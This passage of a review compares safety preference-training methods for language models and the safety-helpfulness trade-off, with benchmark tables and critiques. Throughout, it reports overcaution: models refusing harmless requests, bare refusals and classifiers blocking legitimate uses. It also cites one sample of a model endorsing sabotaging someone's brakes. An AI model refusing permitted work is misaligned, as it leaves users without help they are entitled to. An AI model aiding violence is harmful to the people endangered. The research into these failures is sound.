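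Suan compares less favourably with DPO than the paper's claim of "superior safety alignment" suggests. DPO had the lower harmful rate in 31 of the 32 combinations, and on average Suan gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. But Suan refused far fewer harmless requests than DPO. One OR-Bench request was for instructions on creating a harmless virtual virus for teaching. The DPO version of Mistral replied that this was against the law, while the Suan version listed the steps, including testing on a virtual machine. Suan also preserved more general knowledge than DPO. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the averages were 59.0% for SFT, 57.7% for Suan, 54.6% for DPO and 49.9% for SafeDPO.

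SafeDPO's low harmful rate is partly misleading. On Gemma 2, its quality score on MT-Bench, a general test, fell from 4.09 after SFT to 1.71, though the score hardly changed on Qwen3. The team warns that safety figures mean little when quality has collapsed.

#### Default settings and chosen settings

The team ran DPO, IPO and SafeDPO with the default settings from their original papers, but selected Suan's settings through its own experiments. It chose τ by testing five values on Llama 3.1 with AlpacaEval, Malicious Instruct and XSTest, the same three benchmarks on which it reported results.

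Choosing τ on the test prompts probably made little difference. Across the five values, the harmful rate on Malicious Instruct ranged from 9.8% to 12.3%, and needless refusals on XSTest ranged from 7.0% to 9.1%. Even the highest of these refusal rates is less than half the 20.2% for DPO on the same model.

The default settings are a bigger concern, because they came from other base models and training set-ups. SafeDPO collapsed on some models and not others, which could easily be because its defaults did not transfer. The team did vary β for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, and reports that Suan stayed ahead on needless refusals and quality at every value. This answers part of the objection, but it covers only one model and one setting, and leaves out others such as SafeDPO's margin.

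Over-refusal under DPO also varies widely between studies. In the SafeDPO team's experiments, a model trained with DPO on harmlessness rankings from the same dataset refused 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with an average of 25.3% here. The two experiments used different base models, pairs, settings and judges. The 21-point difference is larger than the gap between DPO and Suan in the table, so DPO's loss alone can't determine how often a model refuses safe prompts.

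*Suan* did not test jailbreaks and leaves them to future work. In the delta learning experiments, refusals of plain requests stayed the same while resistance to jailbreaks fell, so *Suan*'s results on plain requests do not show how well the model resists jailbreaks, which is an important part of its safety.

### From cybercrime to violence

A model may learn to refuse the kinds of harmful request in its training data and still help with other kinds. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF examples about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag.

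They compared SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO resembles PPO but has no value function. It samples several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage from the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer that scores above the group's average becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

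The researchers also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model writes a new answer to each violence prompt. That answer becomes the chosen one and the dataset's original answer becomes the rejected one. Llama trained with GRPO had a safety score of 39.5% on violence prompts when the reward model was trained on cybercrime preferences, and 95.6% when it was trained on the pseudo-labelled pairs. With pseudo-labelling, every objective except PPO gave Llama a score above 95%.

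Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the objective. For safety, this result follows partly from the experiment's setup, because pseudo-labelling trains the model on the kind of harm used in the test. Developers can do this only for dangers they have already thought of. The moderation filter also passes both refusals and irrelevant replies, and the safety test included no harmless prompts.

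The same study gives one of the strongest examples of safety changing with the objective while the data stay fixed. After SFT on the pseudo-labelled data, OLMo scored 95.6% on violence prompts. Further training on the same data with DPO reduced this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. DPO did not cause this drop on Llama. The chosen and rejected answers came from different writers, so OLMo may have learned to recognise the writer, as in the experiments where GPT-4o's answers made poor training data. The researchers suggest only that DPO can overwrite what SFT taught.

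*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that better data alone cannot make safety robust, because some training leaves a model's safe behaviour sensitive to small changes in its parameters. The OLMo result is compatible with that view.

Without pseudo-labelling, KTO did best on OLMo. Applied directly to the pre-trained model, it reached 76.5% on violence prompts, compared with 58.1% for DPO. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, DPO was much safer than KTO on unfamiliar prompts.

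The study's broader claim that direct methods transfer badly needs some care. It rests mainly on a summarisation task, in which the models learned from Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. These are the percentages of Llama's summaries that a judge preferred to the human-written ones:

| Objective, trained on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
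| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

All three methods did about equally well on news articles, but DPO did much better than the other two on Reddit posts. This gives DPO by far the largest gap between the two columns. The researchers read that gap as a sign of overspecialisation, but a developer would lose almost nothing on news articles by choosing DPO.

They also tested separately how much the quality and the subject of the larger model's answers mattered. DPO's score on news rose from 58.1% to 62.9% when that model wrote new summaries of Reddit posts, and to 78.5% when it wrote summaries of news articles. Most of the benefit therefore came from relevant prompts, not better answers. Nobody has repeated this comparison on the safety prompts, where it would be more useful.

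### Same pairs, different losses

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compare the effects of data and objective more directly in *Safe at the Margins*. They worked with Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, which had no explicit safety training.

For unsafe prompts, the preferred answer was a refusal written by GPT-4o, and the rejected answer was SEA-Lion's original reply. For safe prompts, the data contained only SEA-Lion's reply, marked as good. DPO needs a pair of answers, so the team used only the unsafe prompts for it. KTO can use both kinds of data, so the team trained with it on all the prompts, and separately on the unsafe prompts alone.

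The test used 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe Singlish prompts. The last column gives the results on TOXIGEN, a set of English statements about 13 minority groups:

| Model | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic replies, TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO without SFT | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
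| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |
| SFT, then KTO on all prompts | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

Models trained with DPO and KTO on the same pairs both refused far too many safe prompts, and KTO's rate was 6.6 points higher. Adding safe prompts to KTO's training data had a much larger effect, cutting its needless refusals by 29.6 points, from 30.6% to 1.0%. Lim and colleagues present this as an advantage of KTO, which it is in practice, because collecting a single good answer is easier than collecting a pair. But a developer could probably reduce DPO's refusals too by adding pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

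The gains from preference training carried over to TOXIGEN under both losses. SFT halved the rate of toxic replies, and the rate fell further, to between 4.5% and 5.9%, in the three versions in the table that had preference training after SFT. The differences between these three are small and don't show that either loss is better. The version with the lowest rate also refused the most safe Singlish prompts of the three, so its rate may be lowest because it refused more often.

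The abstract says that the method reduced toxicity by 99%, but the table shows a fall from 50.5% to 8.7%, an 83% reduction. The 99% seems to refer to refusals. The SFT model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet the toxicity classifier flagged 9.8% of its replies. The classifier must therefore have flagged many refusals, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the prompt, so differences of a point or two in the toxicity column mean very little.

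### PPO and DPO after the 2024 dispute

In 2024, Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues separately found that well-run PPO could do better than DPO, which challenged the idea that DPO had made PPO unnecessary. Ivison and colleagues also found that the choice of preference data mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms. The experiments used models that are now long out of date.

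Later work has not shown any one objective to be safest overall. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, DPO was safer on one unfamiliar test and PPO on the other. Karouzos and colleagues had much less success with PPO, which reduced Llama's score on familiar posts in their summarisation task from 59.6% after SFT to 44.3%. They attribute this partly to PPO's instability. Pseudo-labelling made Llama safe under every objective except PPO. PPO can evidently produce a very safe model, but it can also fail on data where simpler methods succeed. DPO failed in a similar way on OLMo, so instability isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

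### Effects that recur

In both the Janiak and *Suan* experiments, safety preference training makes a model much safer under every objective tested when SFT has taught it to follow general instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The Singlish experiment shows that SFT can produce much of this improvement itself if its examples include good refusals.

Heavy over-refusal after DPO on safety data also appears in the *Suan* and Singlish results. The Singlish experiment traces most of it to missing examples of harmless requests. The objective or its settings must matter too, because IPO and Suan refused few harmless prompts after training on the same kind of pairs as DPO. The evidence that ORPO fails on unfamiliar harmful prompts is weaker. Karouzos and colleagues also found that ORPO lost much of its advantage on unfamiliar summaries, but DPO and KTO lost even more.

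SafeDPO is one of the few specialised safety objectives that other teams have tested, and its advantage over DPO was smaller in their experiments. In the *Suan* experiments, its average harmful rate was lower than DPO's on Malicious Instruct (3.2% against 9.7%) and AdvBench (1.7% against 5.6%), but slightly higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. In the B-DPO team's tests, SafeDPO beat DPO by only 1.6 to 2.5 points on StrongREJECT. Both teams were promoting a rival method, but they also gave DPO pairs or baselines that were already fairly safe, so SafeDPO's relabelling had less to correct. Its tendency to refuse harmless prompts recurred, at 17.7% on XSTest compared with 12.4% in its own paper.

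The evidence for Suan, BSO, B-DPO, CompassDPO and KTO-S comes from the teams that designed them. Each of the first four did best overall in its own team's comparison, but none of those comparisons included the other three. Lim and colleagues propose KTO-S, a variant of KTO, for smoother training. After SFT, it lowered toxicity by only 0.2 points compared with KTO and raised needless refusals from 1.0% to 4.1%.

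## Whether safer models must be less helpful

Suan refused fewer harmless requests than DPO but was less safe. SafeDPO was safer than its rivals in tests run by its own team, but it refused more harmless requests. Results like these support the view that developers give up some helpfulness to make models safer. When a model is unsure whether a request is dangerous, it risks helping an attacker if it answers and turning away an honest user if it refuses.

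The opposing view is that most of the loss in helpfulness comes from how developers train their models. Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, so some of the loss came from the labels. Other researchers blame conflicting training updates, or training that teaches a model when to refuse but not what a safe answer looks like. If they are right, better training could make a model both safer and more helpful.

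### Pareto frontiers

Whether a model can improve on both counts depends partly on how good it already is. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 60% | 79.0% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 80% | 85.0% |
| Model 3 | 88% | 75% | 81.5% |

Model 2 is better than Model 3 on both measures, so it dominates Model 3. The developer of Model 3 could make it safer without making it less helpful. Models 1 and 2 do not dominate each other, and together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other available model dominates. Choosing between them means accepting either less safety or less helpfulness. But the frontier includes only existing models. A new training method might produce a model that dominates both, so the frontier doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

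Averaging the safety and helpfulness scores hides the loss of safety. Model 2's average is six points higher than Model 1's, although it gives harmful answers five times as often (10% against 2%). Weighting the scores differently would not fully solve this problem. Suppose a fourth model scored 93% for safety and 68% for helpfulness. No weighting would rank it first, even though it would be on the frontier and would be the only model to suit a developer who needed at least 92% for safety and 65% for helpfulness.

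### Conflicting updates

Adding weighted losses causes a similar problem during training. Developers who have one set of pairs ranked for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can calculate a DPO loss for each set, weight the two losses, and add them. Each update then follows a weighted average of the two gradients, which can make the model better at one goal but worse at the other.

In a model with only two adjustable numbers, helpfulness might improve fastest when they change in the direction (4, 1), and harmlessness when they change in the direction (−1, 1). Weighting the two directions equally gives an update of (1.5, 1). The dot product of this update with each direction approximates its effect on that goal, so helpfulness gains about 7 and harmlessness loses about 0.5. An update of (0, 1) would have improved both.

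*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RACO that looks for such steps. It needs ranked pairs for each goal but no reward model. RACO adapts an earlier technique, conflict-averse gradient descent, which searches near the weighted update for the step whose smallest gain on any goal is as large as possible. A constant c limits how far from the weighted update it searches. In the example, c = 0.4 changes the update to about (0.99, 1.51), which improves helpfulness by 5.5 and harmlessness by 0.5.

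If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses and w₁ and w₂ are the developer's weights, RACO subtracts a multiple of the following quantity from the model's parameters:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}, \qquad g_0 = w_1g_1+w_2g_2, \qquad \tilde g = \min(p_1,w_1)\,g_1+\min(p_2,w_2)\,g_2$$

The search supplies p₁ and p₂, the two goals' weights in the correction. RACO adds the minimum, which stops either weight from exceeding the one the developer gave that goal.

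A worked example in the paper shows why this cap matters. The two goals rank every pair in opposite orders, and the developer gives them weights of 5% and 95%. Without the cap, the correction gives the minor goal a weight of 69%. One step then lowers both losses slightly, from 1.41 to 1.39 for the minor goal and from 0.41 to 0.39 for the major one. With the cap, the major goal's loss falls further, to 0.33, but the minor goal's rises to 1.51. RACO therefore follows the developer's priorities, but a step can still worsen the minor goal, which would make the model less safe if that goal were safety.

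Chen and colleagues also proved that training settles at a point where no small change to the model would lower both losses. Their proof shows that any point where the ordinary weighted loss stops improving has this property, so plain weighting can end at such a point too. The claim that RACO will reach a better frontier therefore depends on the experiments, not the theorem.

#### RACO on BeaverTails

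For the safety experiments, the team used BeaverTails and 4-billion-parameter models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It compared RACO with plain weighted DPO and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training. Each method trained models at five weightings, and public reward and cost models scored the answers. RACO generally had the better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, though, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than some rivals and substantially more helpful, so a developer who cares most about safety might reasonably choose one of those rivals.

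GPT-5.1 also compared the answers directly. Its instructions were to consider both qualities but to put harmlessness first. The table shows RACO's lower and higher win rates against its two rivals:

| Starting model | Equal weights | 80% weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 50.6% and 59.0% | 53.0% and 66.3% |
| Qwen3, base | 49.4% and 64.5% | 53.6% and 54.2% |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 47.0% and 48.8% | 54.8% and 63.9% |
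| Gemma 3, base | 59.0% and 71.1% | 70.5% and 76.5% |

With an 80% weight on harmlessness, RACO lost to both rivals on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, winning 45.8% and 47.6% of the comparisons. It also lost to one rival on the base Qwen model, winning 43.4%. The judge was instructed to put harmlessness first, so it will favour a rival that gives up more helpfulness to be safe. The same instruction makes RACO's results in the last column more impressive, because they suggest its models stayed safer when training mostly rewarded helpfulness.

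All these win rates are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each comes from 166 comparisons. The margin of error would then be about 7.6 points, and half the results in the table would be too close to 50% to rule out chance.

The printed examples are more persuasive than some of the win rates. In one, a user writes that he will break the bicycle brakes of someone who annoys him. With an 80% weight on helpfulness, the AMoPO model calls this a great plan and suggests secretly making the brakes less effective. The RACO model tells him not to do it and suggests talking to the person or reporting the behaviour.

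Another example shows how a high safety weight can make a model needlessly unhelpful. Asked for an explicit sex scene between two adults, a RACO model with an 80% weight on harmlessness refuses in one sentence. With equal weights, the model also refuses but offers to help with a romantic scene. The researchers think the offer could still carry some risk, but the bare refusal seems only slightly safer and gives the user no help. The researchers report no test of over-refusal, so it is unclear how often the model refuses harmless requests this way.

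### The ceiling account

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict between safety and helpfulness to the prompts rather than the updates. Developers usually teach safety with harmful requests and helpfulness with harmless ones, so no single example requires the model to be both safe and helpful. The researchers argue that the model then learns to meet the safety goal with stock refusals. They call this limit a ceiling because collecting more answers to the same prompts does not raise it.

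To test this, the researchers sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt from a version of Llama 3 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). More than 30% of the answers to harmful prompts received the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5, and sampling more answers did not help. The researchers did not count stock refusals, so their evidence for that part of the explanation is indirect.

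The scoring method also causes part of the limit on how helpful a safer model can appear. The judge's instructions were to ignore whether an answer was dangerous and score only how well it did what the user asked, so even a well-worded refusal to explain how to install spyware deserves a low score. Training should not aim to remove this kind of trade-off.

The next experiment is better evidence, because it measured helpfulness on general instructions. The researchers built preference pairs from the sampled answers and trained the model with DPO on the safety and helpfulness data, either one after the other or together. They measured harmlessness on AdvBench and helpfulness as a win rate on AlpacaEval:

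| Training | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| One after the other, 16 answers per prompt | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| One after the other, 64 answers per prompt | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Together, 16 answers per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Together, 64 answers per prompt | 99.4% | 54.3% |

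Safety training alone lowered the model's helpfulness on general instructions by 14 points. Training on safety and helpfulness data together made the model both safer and more helpful than it had been after SFT. But its helpfulness stayed 14 points below that of the model trained only to be helpful, and using four times as many samples didn't narrow the gap. This fits the idea of a ceiling on helpfulness. However, training on both together gave a higher helpfulness win rate than training on one after the other, by 15 points with 16 answers per prompt and by 8 points with 64. If the training schedule moves the ceiling that much, the prompts can't be the only thing that sets it.

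#### Fusing harmless and harmful requests

The proposed remedy, MORA (multi-objective reward assimilation), changes the prompts rather than adding richer labels to the answers. It takes harmful prompts on which the model scores badly for helpfulness and has a language model combine each with an unrelated harmless request. For example, a user might ask for a soup recipe and then add, "by the way, how do I read my partner's messages?" A good answer gives the recipe but declines to help with the messages, so a blanket refusal no longer scores well.

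MORA writes four versions of each combined prompt, and the model in training answers each version eight times. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores it. MORA discards versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, it keeps the version with the widest gap between the best safe answer's reward and the worst unsafe answer's. Those two answers become the chosen and rejected answers for DPO.

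Huang and colleagues replaced the purely harmful prompts in their training data with 5,856 of these combined prompts. When they trained for both goals together, MORA had a harmless ratio of 96.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%, beating every other method in the comparison on both measures. MO-ODPO was nearly as harmless, at 95.0%, but its win rate was only 69.1%. MODPO came closest on helpfulness, at 75.0%, but its harmless ratio was only 69.4%. The paper reports that MORA led the best rival by an average of 4.6 points, but its figures give 5.8.

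In a further test, the researchers kept 10,000 ordinary safety pairs and gradually added MORA's pairs, up to 5,000. Helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, while the harmless ratio stayed above 97%. This makes it less likely that MORA's advantage came only from removing bad safety data, although the total amount of data also grew.

These results are good evidence that some of the lost helpfulness is avoidable. They agree with the Singlish experiment, in which adding harmless prompts to the safety data almost eliminated needless refusals. But it isn't clear that the two requests have to share a prompt. A useful control would be to train on the same requests in separate prompts, choosing answers by the same method.

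Llama Guard 3 also labelled MORA's training answers and judged the test answers, so the harmless ratio is partly circular. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, and the paper reports no tests on jailbreaks or harmless questions that look dangerous. A model could pass both of the paper's tests and still refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

### Safe-completions

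Some requests have both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's short announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a holiday or building a bomb, and a model trained to either answer or refuse has to guess which.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how easily this guess can change. They asked OpenAI's o3, which had been through refusal training, for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when they asked for the same details in more suspicious wording.

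Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's intent. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and multiplies them:

$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something useful. These invented scores show what the reward favours for the spyware request:

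| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to install a hidden app | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Warns the user and suggests a conversation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Describes such apps in borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. A bare refusal earns little, so training pushes the model towards more helpful safe answers. The last row shows a weakness, because the borderline answer earns more than the fully safe one. The product therefore doesn't set a strict limit on harm, although Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within such a limit. How well the method works depends on how sharply the safety score falls when an answer begins to break the policy.

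#### Results at OpenAI

The cleanest test compared two models with a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They had the same architecture, other training data and amount of safety training, and differed only in their approach to safety. Both were tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader found the safe-completion model safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, though it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about crime. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. However, this scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model trained to add advice and alternatives was almost certain to score higher.

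In a better check, three to five people compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model was which. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. This is probably the strongest evidence that refusal training itself makes a model needlessly unhelpful, because people judged the safe-completion model more helpful and no less safe.

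OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. The models differ in many other ways, so the new training may account for only part of the gain.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were usually less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one on these prompts and about half a point more helpful.

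An independent test would be valuable because OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy and built the AI graders. The team had also rewritten its policy on crime to allow general information that the old rules had excluded, so some of the extra helpfulness could come from the new rules rather than the new reward.

Safe-completions also reduce the loss of helpfulness without eliminating it. When a user asked GPT-5 the engineering version of the firework question, it withheld the numbers and recommended safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified equipment. That is much better than a bare refusal, but a licensed firework technician would have found o3's full answer more useful. If the same details would help both a technician and a bomb maker, and the model can't tell them apart, no training objective can make it give the details only to the technician.

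*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain their objections and suggest safer alternatives instead of just refusing. Its own method leaves the model's decision to refuse unchanged and tries to make the refusal more constructive.

### What developers reported in 2026

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. So, at least on single requests, a model can have both a high harmless rate and a low over-refusal rate. In longer conversations, Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

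The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a result closer to a trade-off. In tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

A model's own over-refusal rate can also understate how often users' legitimate questions are turned away, because it leaves out those blocked by separate classifiers. Anthropic runs classifiers that can block a request or an answer. In the September 2026 card that covers Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at cybersecurity, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. The classifiers had fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to block something than Opus 5's.

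None of these statements gives a reliable ranking of developers. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that human reviewers had rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe. The difference of nearly nine points doesn't show that Claude was safer, because the tests were different. Anthropic used requests that broke its own rules. OpenAI used prompts about illegal behaviour that ranged from harmless to malicious, and its reviewers applied their own idea of safety.

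Over-refusal is just as hard to compare. Anthropic reports how often a model refuses harmless requests, while OpenAI's safe-completion paper mainly scores how helpful the safe answers are. The same model's results can also differ between products. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than through its programming interface without a system prompt. Comparisons between versions are therefore most useful when the developer has kept the prompts, rules, grader and system prompt the same.
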